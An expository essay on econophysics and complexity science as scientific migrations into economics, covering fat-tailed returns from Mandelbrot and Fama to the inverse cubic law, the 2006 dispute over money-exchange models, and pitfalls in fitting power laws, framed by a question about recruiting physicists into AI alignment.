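# Econophysics, Complexity Science and Other Scientific Migrations That Struggled for Acceptance

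## Background: statistical physics, complexity and acceptance

Econophysics applies the methods of statistical physics to economic and financial questions, and is mostly done by people who trained as physicists. Complexity science is broader and looks for principles common to systems of many interacting parts, such as molecules, species or traders. Both took shape between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, and both sent researchers into subjects that other people already worked on: stock prices, incomes, the sizes of firms, and later the structure of social networks. The host fields, meaning the disciplines already established in those subjects, mostly carried on without the newcomers. Economists and sociologists rejected some of the work, ignored more of it, recognised some of it as a repeat of their own results, and adopted a few parts. It is still disputed whether that reception reflected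 the quality of the work, the manners of the migrants or the hosts' resistance to outsiders.

People who recruit for AI alignment, research on making AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to care about the answer, because some of them want to organise a migration of their own. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on what its author thinks went wrong in the field, puts the ability needed for the hardest problems at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, and proposes that physicists who join should form a community mostly separate from the existing one. The precedents usually cited are successes. Harman and Dietrich, in *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, credit physicists who moved into biology with stimulating much of the molecular revolution of the late twentieth century. But people remember that migration because it worked, and someone who looks only at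 molecular biology can't tell which of its features produced the success and which ones the failed migrations had too.

### Many parts, predictable totals

A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules. Nobody can follow them individually, yet the pressure on the walls of the container is steady and easy to predict. Statistical mechanics, which Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs developed in the nineteenth century, explains why by assigning probabilities to what the parts do and deriving the behaviour of the whole. Coin tosses are the simplest example. In 100 tosses, the number of heads typically strays from 50 by about 5, or 10 per cent. With $N$ independent tosses the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so for $10^{22}$ tosses it is one part in a hundred billion. In *The Rise of Econophysics*, a history that goes back to the 1890s, Tusset (2026) identifies this shift of attention from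 individuals to aggregates as the crux of every attempt to carry statistical mechanics into economics.

Coins don't influence one another, though, and the physics that inspired econophysics concerns parts that do. The standard case is the critical point. Water at ordinary pressure jumps from dense liquid to thin vapour when it boils. At higher temperatures and pressures the jump is smaller, and at one particular combination (about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres) it vanishes, so that liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Kadanoff (2014), in *Innovations in Statistical Physics*, explains what happens there with the Ising model, a deliberately crude picture of a fluid as a grid of boxes, each of either high or low density, in which dense boxes attract other dense boxes. When the model is cold, the boxes clump into huge islands. When it is hot, heat shakes them into a fine-grained mixture.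 At the critical temperature islands of all sizes appear at once. The typical size $\xi$ of an island obeys

$$\xi = a\,t^{-\nu}$$

where $t$ is the distance from the critical temperature, $a$ is roughly the range of the forces between the parts, and $\nu$ is a number that physicists call a critical exponent. As $t$ goes to zero $\xi$ grows without limit. Distant parts of the fluid then fluctuate together, and the coin-tossing argument, which needs independence, no longer works.

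Kadanoff's own contribution, which came in one week at Christmas 1965, was to ask what the model looks like from further away. Replace each block of three by three boxes with a single larger box, and give it the density of the majority. The result looks like another Ising fluid. Kadanoff assumed that it really is one, only with a different distance from its critical point: if the boxes become $l$ times wider, then $t$ becomes $l^{y}t$ for some unknown number $y$. The islands themselves have not changed size, so the old and new descriptions must agree:

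$$a\,t^{-\nu} = (la)\,(l^{y}t)^{-\nu} = a\,t^{-\nu}\,l^{\,1-\nu y}$$

This can hold for every $l$ only if $\nu = 1/y$. So an exponent that experimenters measure depends on how the description changes with scale. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a full method of calculation, the renormalization group, in which the theorist zooms out repeatedly.

Most differences between one material and another shrink towards zero as the steps repeat. This explains universality, the finding that very different systems obey the same laws near a critical point. Water and uniaxial magnets (whose atoms can point only in one of two opposite directions) consist of different atoms under different forces but have identical critical exponents. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) treats this example as philosophically decisive. According to Kadanoff, what remains after zooming out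 depends mostly on the symmetry of the original problem.

This greatly affected physicists' taste in models. A theorist who wants the exponents of water can ignore the shape of the water molecule, work on a grid of two-coloured boxes, and get exactly the right exponents. Leaving out details had solved a problem that years of detailed calculation had not. In *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, a physicist's account from inside the movement, Bouchaud (2026) writes that the renormalization group showed that large-scale laws can be insensitive to small-scale details, which made it natural to look for universality in market fluctuations.

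However, the result that details do not matter holds only for particular quantities under particular conditions. The critical exponents are universal, but the critical temperature is not. Iron loses its magnetism at a much higher temperature than nickel because of details that don't affect the exponents. *Crackling Noise and Avalanches*, an introduction to the theory, also points out that most thermal phase transitions are not continuous and don't have structure on all scales. It gives a more everyday relative of universality as well, which is that most liquids flow according to the same equations, and their molecules matter only through density and viscosity. Kadanoff noticed how widely the vocabulary of universality had spread, and expected that people would one day apply it to pop music. But it was a guess that an economy would meet the conditions under which the physics holds.

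### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which the number of cases larger than $x$ falls as $x$ to a fixed negative power. Econophysicists looked for power laws everywhere, but the best-known one in economics is the work of an economist. In 1896–97 Vilfredo Pareto proposed that the number $N$ of people with incomes above $x$ follows

$$N = \frac{A}{x^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$, the tail exponent, close to 1.5 across countries and periods. Suppose that 8,000 people in a city earn more than $100,000. Quadrupling the threshold divides the count by $4^{1.5} = 8$, so 1,000 people earn more than $400,000, and 125 earn more than $1.6 million. The divisor is 8 at every level, however rich the people one starts from. With a tail exponent of 3 it would be 64, and only two people would remain above $1.6 million. The smaller the exponent, the more common the extremes.

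Extreme values become rare far faster under a normal (Gaussian) curve. About one case in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average, one in 32,000 more than four, and roughly one in $10^{15}$ more than eight. Statisticians call a tail fat when extreme values are much more frequent than this.

A power law in economic data is weak evidence of closeness to a critical point. Physicists make the connection because neither power laws nor the islands at a critical point have a typical scale. But Bouchaud lists two other common reasons for the absence of a scale: random growth in proportion to size, and the pooling of unlike processes that operate on different scales.

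### What economists wanted from a model

In a 1996 talk to evolutionary economists, later republished online as *Paul Krugman Is an "Evolution Groupie"*, the economist Paul Krugman defined economics as the study of what emerges from interactions among intelligent, self-interested individuals. Since Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), theorists had adopted a much stricter version, in which individuals choose the best of all feasible options and their interaction ends in equilibrium. Krugman knew these assumptions were unrealistic, and cited a recent home renovation as evidence, but he defended them because they simplify problems that would otherwise be too complicated to analyse. He also advised anyone who thought economics resembled physics to try explaining supply and demand to a physicist, because building up aggregates from individual decisions is not how physicists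 think.

Economic equilibrium is a state in which no agent wants to change its plan given what the others do. Farmer, a physicist, and Geanakoplos, an economist, argued about the subject for eight years before writing *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008). The paper sets out four assumptions behind the classic version of equilibrium: each agent is too small to affect prices, each does the best it can at those prices, total demand equals total supply, and agents have correct models of the world. Under these assumptions, everyone's plans succeed. For example, a mother finds the bread she wants at the going price, and the shop has no loaves left at closing time.

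Equilibrium in this sense does not require constant prices. In the financial version, agents plan for every possible sequence of events, and when a drought arrives, prices move as the agents expected them to in a drought. A physicist who takes "equilibrium" to mean that a system has settled down will misread the economist's claim. The theory still has real gaps. Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved in 1954 that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. The obvious explanation of how a market reaches it is that prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where supply exceeds demand, but this process can cycle forever without coming close to equilibrium.

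Economists knew about such gaps without physicists pointing them out. In 1987, Arrow summarised the state of economics for a mixed audience. *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics* (Fontana, 2009) recounts that he put competitive equilibrium and rational expectations at the centre, with linear statistical models on the empirical side, and then said that many phenomena escaped both. He wanted additional tools for those cases and did not expect the existing approach to be replaced.

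The disagreement over individual choice was therefore sharper than a dispute about realism. Tusset writes that in statistical mechanics it is superfluous to interpret what drives an exchange, since what matters is the resulting distribution. Most economists see what drives an exchange as the subject of their field. People, unlike molecules, change their behaviour when a government announces a new tax.

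Economists also expected formal statistical inference, and above all a solution to the identification problem, which is whether the data can distinguish a proposed mechanism from its rivals. Durlauf (2005), a critical survey titled *Complexity and Empirical Economics* by an economist who had himself worked on complex systems, found this question neglected. Complexity researchers prize emergent properties, which exist only at the level of the whole, and universal ones, which don't depend on the details of the parts. Durlauf points out that the first welfare theorem has both. This textbook result holds that a competitive equilibrium leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Finding emergence or universality in an economy is therefore no evidence against standard theory. Bouchaud, by contrast, defends studying graphs, comparing scales and using toy models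 to organise the facts before worrying about axioms. He concedes that this approach, though routine in physics, has sometimes seemed improper in economics.

Yee (2021), in *Econophysics (Making Sense of a Chimera)*, makes the dispute more tractable by separating the export of mathematical methods from the export of physical mechanisms, and concludes that the first is often justified and the second is not. Using a technique to separate signal from noise in a large table of numbers requires few assumptions about the economy, while claiming that traders align with their neighbours as atoms do in a magnet requires much stronger ones.

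### A short chronology

The Santa Fe Institute grew out of discussions among senior scientists at Los Alamos, led by the chemist George Cowan. According to German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own account, the founders incorporated it in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute because a treatment centre for alcoholics held the name they wanted, which they later bought for $5,000. They hoped for an endowment of about $250 million, but the whole budget for 1986 was $97,000. John Reed of Citicorp, whose economists had not foreseen the bank's heavy losses in Latin America, paid for a workshop in September 1987 that brought together ten economists and ten natural scientists. He then paid for a research programme, which started in 1988. *A Brief History of the Emergence of Complexity Economics* (Beinhocker, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) traces the label "complexity economics" to a 1999 article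 by the economist W. Brian Arthur.

Econophysics had no such headquarters. *Econophysics* (2009), a review of the field, identifies a 1991 article by Rosario Mantegna on the Milan stock exchange as the first analysis of financial data in a physics journal. The physicist H. Eugene Stanley coined the word "econophysics" at a conference in Kolkata in 1995, according to *Development of Econophysics* (2021), and it appeared in print the next year. The first meeting under that name took place in Budapest in July 1997, with 60 participants and an opening talk by Stanley on whether statistical physics could contribute to economics. In *Sicily and the development of Econophysics* (2014), Mantegna recalls that some of the scientific committee for a 1998 workshop in Palermo still strongly preferred "statistical finance", and that the organisers put both terms in the title. Mantegna and Stanley's *An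 Introduction to Econophysics*, usually considered the first textbook, is dated 2000, though some historians give 1999.

### Five signs of acceptance

By the early 2000s econophysics had conferences, a textbook and a growing literature, and courses followed. Jovanovic and Schinckus (2013), in *The History of Econophysics' Emergence*, document this growth in detail, and nearly all of it took place inside physics. A group can flourish in its home discipline while the host field takes no notice, so acceptance has to mean uptake by the host. Five signs of it are observable:

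- Host journals publish the work, including the ones that economists (or sociologists, or biologists) read for reasons other than curiosity about physics.
- Researchers in the host field cite it, and cite it because they use it. A citation in a list of mistaken approaches counts for little.
- Teachers in the host field put it in their courses and textbooks, with or without the migrants' names attached.
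- Departments in the host field hire the migrants or their students.
- Practitioners use it. For finance this means banks, funds and regulators, who may adopt a method that academic economists never discuss.

These signs can disagree, often in informative ways. For example, traders may use a method that professors ignore, and its history will differ from that of a method that professors cite but nobody uses.

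They also do not measure whether the work was right. Researchers can overlook good work and adopt work they later regret. Louis Bachelier's 1900 thesis applied the mathematics of random motion to option prices, but according to Tusset, it was not translated into English until the 1960s, when Samuelson rediscovered it. Catastrophe theory, a mathematical treatment of sudden jumps, was applied across the social sciences in the 1970s, but economists gradually abandoned it after critics attacked how its enthusiasts used it.

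## Large price swings: Mandelbrot, Fama and the physicists' rediscovery

The charge that econophysicists repeated known results is easiest to check for large price swings, because economists and physicists measured the same thing about thirty years apart. Both studied returns, the relative price changes over a minute, a day or a month, usually computed as changes in the logarithm of the price. Both also argued against the same model, dating back to Bachelier, which treats a day's return as the sum of many small independent changes, one per transaction. If those changes have a finite variance (the average squared distance from the mean), their sum is approximately normal, by the central limit theorem.

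### Cotton prices and stable distributions

In 1961 the Harvard economist Hendrik Houthakker invited Benoit Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM, to give a seminar on Pareto's law of incomes. Salazar (2016), in *Fama and the emergence of econophysics*, recounts that Mandelbrot saw nearly the same diagram he was about to draw on the blackboard in Houthakker's office. Houthakker's diagram showed cotton prices. He had given up trying to model them and challenged Mandelbrot to take over.

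Mandelbrot published his answer in 1963. *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis* (Fama, 1963) describes the two main tests. First, Mandelbrot computed the average squared return of cotton from longer and longer samples, up to 1,300 days. If returns followed a normal curve, this average would settle down as the sample grew, but for cotton it kept jumping about. Second, he plotted the logarithm of the share of returns larger than $x$ against the logarithm of $x$. On such a plot, a power law is a straight line whose slope is minus the tail exponent, and the exponent for cotton came out at about 1.7.

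He proposed that returns follow a stable distribution, also called a Lévy distribution after the mathematician Paul Lévy. "Stable" means that the sum of independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a stretch. Few of these curves have a simple formula, but their characteristic functions do. A characteristic function is the average of $e^{itX}$ over all values of the return $X$, and for a symmetric stable distribution it satisfies

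$$\log E\left[e^{itX}\right] = i\delta t - \gamma |t|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 2$$

Here $\delta$ sets the centre, $\gamma$ the width and $\alpha$ the weight of the tails. When $n$ independent returns are added, these logarithms add, so $\delta$ becomes $n\delta$ and $\gamma$ becomes $n\gamma$, while $\alpha$ stays the same. The distribution is normal when $\alpha = 2$. Lévy showed that for any smaller value the tails follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The spread of an $n$-day return grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$, so a five-day return is 2.2 times as spread out as a daily one if $\alpha$ is 2, and 2.6 times if $\alpha$ is 1.7.

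Stable distributions are also the only possible limits for sums of many independent, identically distributed changes. Mandelbrot could therefore keep Bachelier's treatment of a day's return as a sum of such changes and drop only the assumption of finite variance.

The variance becomes infinite for the following reason. Suppose that a fraction $x^{-\alpha}$ of returns exceeds $x$, for every $x$ above 1. Returns between 1 and some limit $L$ then contribute to the average square

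$$\int_1^L x^2 \,\alpha x^{-\alpha-1}\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\left(L^{2-\alpha}-1\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is 3, this equals $3(1 - 1/L)$ and never exceeds 3, however large the returns we include. If $\alpha$ is 1.7, it grows without limit as $L^{0.3}$, because larger returns are rarer but their squares more than compensate. Any actual sample has a finite variance, but a single new extreme day can change it drastically even after years of data, as Mandelbrot saw in cotton prices.

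### Fama's thirty stocks

Eugene Fama, then a doctoral student at Chicago with Mandelbrot as one of his advisers, tested the idea on shares. *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (Fama, 1965) used daily prices of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, mostly from late 1957 to September 1962. If price changes followed a normal curve, a given stock would move by more than five standard deviations about once in 7,000 years, but moves of that size happened every three to four years. Earlier researchers who saw such outliers tended to look for a special cause and then exclude them, but Fama objected that an investor can't exclude them.

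Fama estimated $\alpha$ in three ways, and the averages across the 30 stocks lay between 1.73 and 1.94. Two of the methods gave values close to 2 for almost every stock, so it was hard to be sure that the true exponents were below 2. The third was erratic, with estimates ranging from 1.02 for Woolworth to 2.80 for International Nickel. For American Tobacco alone, its estimates ranged from 0.46 to 18.54, depending on where the sample started and ended. Still, he concluded that the stable hypothesis fitted better than the normal one.

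He also pointed out that when price changes follow a normal distribution, a large fall over several months is usually the sum of many small ones. Under a stable distribution with $\alpha$ below 2, it usually comes from a few abrupt drops, so the market may jump straight past the price at which an investor has left an order to sell.

### Why finance gave up infinite variance

Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, which was becoming a foundation of academic finance, measures risk by variance. An efficient portfolio has the highest expected return for its variance. Fama pointed out that this comparison is meaningless if all the variances are infinite. Least-squares regression also relies on finite variance. Paul Cootner, who edited an influential 1964 collection on stock prices, wrote of Mandelbrot, "If he is right, almost all of our statistical tools are obsolete", but he wanted more assurance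 before abandoning them.

Fama had worked out a version of portfolio theory for returns with stable distributions. It used other measures of spread, and he recommended the mean absolute deviation, which averages the distances from the mean without squaring them. But nobody knew how estimates of $\alpha$ behave in samples of a given size, and Fama thought this was probably the hypothesis's most important shortcoming. He dropped the subject after about 1970, and his 1976 textbook *Foundations of Finance* treated monthly returns as normally distributed.

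Salazar reads this as a preference for convenient theory over established facts, which is partly right but too harsh. Physicists found infinite variance just as awkward. Jovanovic and Schinckus note in *Econophysics* that stable processes spread through physics only once theorists had found ways to make their variance finite. Economists also had an empirical reason to drop the hypothesis. If returns are stable, monthly returns should have tails exactly as fat as daily ones, but Lux (2008) explains in *Applications of Statistical Physics in Finance and Economics* that returns look more normal the longer the period measured. Fama had already conceded in 1965 that some fat-tailed distribution with finite variance might describe the data equally well.

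Economists also took Mandelbrot's hypothesis seriously and tested it before they abandoned it. He had a visiting professorship at Harvard, a journal of the Chicago business school published his paper, and one of the school's best students wrote his thesis on the hypothesis. It's hard to see this as a closed profession turning away an outsider.

### Changing volatility

The economist Clark (1971) proposed a rival account of cotton futures, in which the price evolves faster on some days than on others, so returns come from a mixture of normal curves of different widths. Suppose, for example, that a stock's standard deviation is 1 per cent on four days out of five and 3 per cent on the fifth. The overall standard deviation is 1.6 per cent, and the stock moves by more than five times that amount about once in 700 trading days, or a little under three years. This is close to the frequency Fama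 counted, even though the variance is finite.

Large price changes also tend to come in bunches. Houthakker had noticed in 1961 that very large deviations in his prices seemed to do this, and Bouchaud quotes Mandelbrot's description: "Large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". Economists call this volatility clustering. A model with independent returns cannot produce it, whether their distribution is stable or normal.

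In 1982 Robert Engle put it into a form that economists could estimate, the ARCH model (for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity):

$$r_t = \sigma_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = a + b\,r_{t-1}^2$$

Today's return $r_t$ is a fresh normal draw $\varepsilon_t$, with variance 1, multiplied by a volatility $\sigma_t$ that depends on yesterday's return through $\sigma_t^2 = a + b r_{t-1}^2$. With $a = 0.27$, $b = 0.73$ and returns in per cent, the standard deviation of today's return is 0.5 per cent if the price did not move yesterday and 4.3 per cent if it fell by 5 per cent. Yesterday's return therefore helps predict the size of today's move, but not its direction.

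Although every shock in this model is normal, the returns have power-law tails. Their exponent $\kappa$ is the positive solution of

$$b^{\kappa/2}\,E|\varepsilon|^{\kappa} = 1$$

which for $b = 0.73$ is almost exactly 3. So economists had a model with finite variance and a cubic tail available well before physicists announced one, though nothing in the model requires that value of $b$.

In ARCH and its generalised version, GARCH (Tim Bollerslev, 1986), the effect of a shock on volatility fades exponentially, but in real markets it fades much more slowly. Lux credits Ding, Engle and Granger with first demonstrating this in 1993. Two groups of physicists found it independently in 1997.

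Meanwhile other economists had returned to the tails themselves. Instead of choosing one formula for all returns, they fitted a power law only to the largest ones. The standard tool was an estimator that the statistician Bruce Hill had published in 1975. It takes the $k$ largest returns, $x_1$ to $x_k$, compares each with the next largest, $x_{k+1}$, and averages:

$$\frac{1}{\hat{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_i}{x_{k+1}}$$

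The estimated exponent is smaller when the extremes lie further beyond the threshold. According to Lux, studies of this kind, beginning with Jansen and de Vries in 1991, led most specialists to reject the stable model because they typically found $\alpha$ significantly above 2. Loretan and Phillips reached a similar conclusion in 1994. By the time physicists entered the field in large numbers, most specialists therefore already thought that price changes had fat tails but a finite variance.

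### The physicists' version

Like Mandelbrot, the physicists began with Lévy distributions. Mantegna favoured one in his 1991 article on the Milan exchange. In 1995 Mantegna and Stanley studied six years of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A Lévy distribution with an exponent of about 1.4 fitted the middle of the data well, but the largest returns were rarer than it implied. They proposed a truncated Lévy distribution, which matches the ordinary one in the centre and then falls off roughly exponentially. Its variance is finite, so sums of returns approach a normal curve, though slowly.

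Three years later Stanley's group at Boston University replaced the exponential cut-off with a second power law. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998), Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues took prices at five-minute intervals for the 1,000 largest American companies and divided each company's returns by their standard deviation to pool the data. They found that the share of returns beyond $x$ fell as $x^{-3}$, from two standard deviations out to a hundred. When they tested the method on artificial data with known tails, it produced the correct exponents.

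Two longer papers followed in 1999. Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues looked at whole markets in *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices*. In *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies*, Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues extended the work on single companies to daily records going back to 1962.

| Data | Observations | Exponent, rises | Exponent, falls | Source |
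|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 US companies, every 5 minutes, 1994–95 | 40 million | 3.10 | 2.84 | Gopikrishnan and colleagues |
| S&P 500, every minute, 1984–96 | 1.2 million | 3.05 | 2.94 | Gopikrishnan and colleagues |
| About 16,000 US companies, daily, 1962–96 | 35 million | 2.96 | 2.70 | Plerou and colleagues |

Daily figures for the Tokyo and Hong Kong indices gave 3.05 and 3.03. Mandelbrot's classic analysis, for comparison, used roughly 2,000 data points.

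The exponent strongly affects how often the most extreme days occur. Under a normal curve, a move of more than ten standard deviations is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times rarer than one of more than five. Under a power law with exponent 3, doubling the threshold divides the frequency by $2^3 = 8$. If a stock passes five standard deviations once in three and a half years, as in Fama's count, it passes ten about once in 28 years with exponent 3, and about once in 11 years with Mandelbrot's 1.7. Under the normal curve, a five-deviation day comes once in 7,000 years, and the wait for a ten-deviation day is longer than $10^{20}$ years. Fama's data covered 30 stocks for about five years, and two of them, AT&T and Goodyear, had a ten-deviation day.

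The 1999 papers also help explain why the stable hypothesis had seemed to fit so well. When the Boston group fitted only the smaller S&P 500 returns, those between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations, they got exponents of 1.6 and 1.7, which lie inside the stable range and match Mandelbrot's figure for cotton. A researcher with a few thousand observations sees mostly returns of this size.

Mandelbrot had also argued that the distributions of daily and monthly returns have similar shapes. The physicists found that the tails of the S&P 500's returns kept their form for periods of up to about four days, then began to drift towards a normal curve. To find out why, they shuffled the one-minute returns into random order, which preserves every return but removes any dependence between them. Sums of the shuffled returns approached a normal curve quickly. So the slow change of shape in real markets comes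 from dependence between returns, probably the clustering of volatility, and doesn't require a stable law.

Plerou and colleagues applied the same method across companies. The index isn't much closer to normal than its members, even though it is a weighted sum of 500 stocks. When they randomised each company's series separately, the artificial index quickly became normal. The real one keeps its fat tails because companies rise and fall together.

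However, Weron showed in *Levy-stable distributions revisited* (2001) that the usual estimators can return an exponent of about 3 for data drawn from a stable distribution with $\alpha$ near 1.8. *On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations in Mexican financial market index* (2011) reports a simulation in which 2,502 values drawn from a stable law with exponent 1.7 gave an estimate of 2.137. This casts some doubt on tail estimates from a few thousand daily returns, including some by economists. The problem is less serious with tens of millions of observations, and the drift towards a normal curve over longer periods is separate evidence against stability. That evidence is stronger for rises than for falls, because Plerou and colleagues saw the positive tail of company returns converge towards a normal curve beyond 16 days, but not the negative tail.

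The Boston group's intraday exponents are well outside the range that a stable distribution allows. This finding is sometimes misreported, as when Jovanovic and Schinckus write in *Econophysics* that intraday data firmly proved Mandelbrot's idea that price changes follow a stable distribution. Bouchaud, who admires Mandelbrot, correctly describes the tails as fat but not Lévy-stable.

### Was it reinvention?

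Lux, an economist who has worked in both fields, writes that econophysics "repeated the thirty-year development in economics within a shorter time interval". This is fair for the main results, since economists had known since the 1960s that returns have fat tails and that large moves cluster. They had also tried the stable distribution and rejected it, and had published tail exponents above 2 seven years before the inverse cubic law. When the physicists corrected the stable hypothesis, they were mainly correcting their own group's earlier papers.

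They were also slow to credit earlier researchers who had found similar results. The 1998 paper's short reference list includes Mandelbrot and a 1996 survey of financial econometrics by Adrian Pagan, but neither Jansen and de Vries nor Lux, whose tail estimates had appeared in 1996. An economist reading the paper would have recognized its conclusion, though it had a new name. But in 1999 Plerou and colleagues acknowledged that earlier independent studies of individual stocks had given similar results, and the group's *Economic Fluctuations and Diffusion*, from December of that year, cites Lux's article.

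The physicists added more than the word "reinvention" suggests. Nobody had measured the tails on anything like 40 million returns, or followed them consistently across time scales from five minutes to several years. The shuffling experiments were simple and informative, and they explained evidence that had misled earlier researchers. An economist could reasonably have called this a very good replication with some useful extensions, which is a respectable contribution but a smaller one than discovering a law of nature.

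The most ambitious claim, implied by the word "law", was that the exponent is 3 in every market, much as water and magnets share their critical exponents. Lux accepted this in 2008, describing the power law of returns as a truly universal property within the social universe. Later evidence is less supportive. *Financial Return Distributions*, a 2021 review, notes that the exponents of individual stocks range from about 2.5 to 4 and that the strength of correlation between stocks can change the tail of an index. It concludes that the inverse cubic pattern is not universal and "cannot be called 'a law'". The cubic pattern remains a rule of thumb. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024) reports exponents slightly above 3 for combined returns from 479 stocks in 2014, and *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) treats the cubic tail as a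 pattern that a realistic artificial market should reproduce.

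## The 2006 dispute over econophysics

Lux had complained before, with three other economists, that econophysics had repeated thirty years of economics. *Worrying trends in econophysics* (Gallegati, Keen and colleagues, 2006) made that complaint and three others. It appeared in *Physica A*, the physics journal that printed much of the field's work. The paper grew out of an econophysics conference in Canberra, and the organisers put it first in the proceedings.

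Two of the four authors were critics of mainstream economics, so they were not defending its territory. Steve Keen had written *Debunking Economics*, and Paul Ormerod had written *The Death of Economics*. Ormerod had also argued in several papers that the lengths of recessions follow a power law. The four accepted that physicists had helped to establish fat tails beyond doubt, and they praised the use of random matrix theory to show how unreliable estimated correlations between assets are. They also credited physicists with finding that growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones, although economists had anticipated this in the early 1960s.

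Their charges were these:

- Econophysicists did not know what economists had already done. One of the four compared this to writing a new paper on quantum physics without citing any earlier work.
- They resisted rigorous statistical methods.
- They expected to find universal regularities in many areas of economic life.
- They explained their findings with unsuitable models, above all ones in which agents exchange a conserved quantity, as colliding molecules exchange energy.

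### Random exchange of money

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, built the best-known model of the last type. Every agent starts with the same amount of money. The computer picks two agents at random, makes one the loser and the other the winner, and moves an amount $\Delta m$ between them:

$$(m_i,\; m_j) \;\to\; (m_i - \Delta m,\; m_j + \Delta m)$$

If the loser cannot pay, nothing happens. Then the computer picks another pair, and so on for many thousands of rounds.

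Suppose three people start with one coin each and exchange one coin at a time. There are ten ways to divide three coins among three people. Every exchange is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run all ten divisions are equally common. A given person has no coins in four of them, one coin in three, two coins in two, and all three coins in one, so the most common holding is zero even though the rule favours nobody.

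With many agents this decline becomes exponential. When two agents are nearly independent, the probability of their holdings $m_1$ and $m_2$ is the product of the separate probabilities. It can depend only on the total $m_1 + m_2$, because an exchange between them changes nothing else. Only an exponential curve turns sums into products in this way, so

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{T}\,e^{-m/T}, \qquad T = \frac{M}{N}$$

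where $M$ is the total money and $N$ the number of agents. $T$ plays the part of temperature, but it is simply the average holding. If the average is $100, then 63 per cent of people have less than that, and about 7 in 1,000 have more than $500.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same curve whether the agents exchanged a fixed sum or a random one, and again after adding firms that borrowed capital, hired workers and sold products. But some rules gave a different curve. If the loser always hands over a third of his own money, the reverse exchange no longer restores the original balances, and hardly anyone ends up near zero. Taxes and subsidies change the curve too. They wrote that their results would apply best to "a closed community of gamblers". Even this curve had already appeared in the work of an economist, Martin Shubik's *The Theory of Money and Financial Institutions* (1999), as *Statistical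 mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010) acknowledges.

Gallegati and colleagues objected that industrial economies generate income by producing things. They allowed that income might be roughly conserved among hunter-gatherers. But a model in which one person's gain is always another's loss cannot explain why almost everyone in a rich country earns more than their great-grandparents did.

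This criticism is partly unfair to Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, who claimed that money is conserved and warned in their abstract against confusing it with wealth, which people can manufacture and destroy. *Colloquium* (2009), a review of the statistical mechanics of money, wealth and income, also bases the argument on individual payments, in which the payer's balance falls by exactly as much as the recipient's rises. This is true and compatible with growing incomes. If a gardener pays a tutor $100 for lessons, and the tutor pays the same $100 back for a trimmed hedge, they have earned $200 between them with a single $100 note. If they do this every week instead of every four weeks, their incomes quadruple while the amount of money stays the same.

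However, the economists wanted an explanation of income, and if total income can quadruple while the amount of money stays constant, as the example shows, then conservation of money explains very little about it. The firms in the extended model do make products, but the model tracks only the payments for them.

Bank lending causes another difficulty, because a loan creates a new deposit. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko kept the total constant by counting debts as negative money. In one simulation the average holding was 1,000, and agents could owe up to 800. The effective temperature rose from 1,000 to 1,800, since $T$ now equals the average plus the debt limit. The spread of the distribution therefore depends on how much lenders let people owe, which the model takes as given. They also conceded that their definition of money differs from the ones economists use, which makes suitable statistics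 hard to find. Their defence is logically sound, but without those statistics few people could test the claim.

An exponential curve also would not explain the very rich people Pareto described. About one person in 22,000 has more than ten times the average under an exponential curve, compared with about one in 160 under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko themselves expected wealth to follow a different distribution, possibly a power law.

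Many physicists did not want to defend the assumption that money is conserved. McCauley, in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, called it "a silly assumption" in an age of credit and pointed out that the groups in Boston, Fribourg, Palermo and several other places did not make it. The economists' strongest criticism therefore applied to one branch of econophysics, but not to most of the work on financial markets.

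### Straight lines on logarithmic scales

The statistical charge reached further. Many physicists had treated a fairly straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales as proof of a power law. Gallegati and colleagues warned that lognormal data can produce such a line as well. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal curve, which happens, for example, when a firm's size is the product of many independent random growth factors. Its density $p(x)$ satisfies

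$$\ln p(x) = \text{constant} - \ln x - \frac{(\ln x - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln x$. Plotted against $\ln x$ this is a parabola, and a small piece of a wide parabola looks straight. With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 2$, the slope is about $-1.6$ at $x = 15$ and $-2.2$ at $x = 150$. The bend is real but gentle, and the largest values, which would reveal it, are also the rarest.

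In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values above 15 from this lognormal distribution, 100 from a power law and 100 from an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight when plotted. They also showed that fitting a line can give the wrong exponent even when the data do follow a power law. For 10,000 artificial values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, a line through the histogram gave 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. (The paper reports exponents for the density, which are larger by one.) *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* had warned in 2004 that such fits can be "grossly erroneous".

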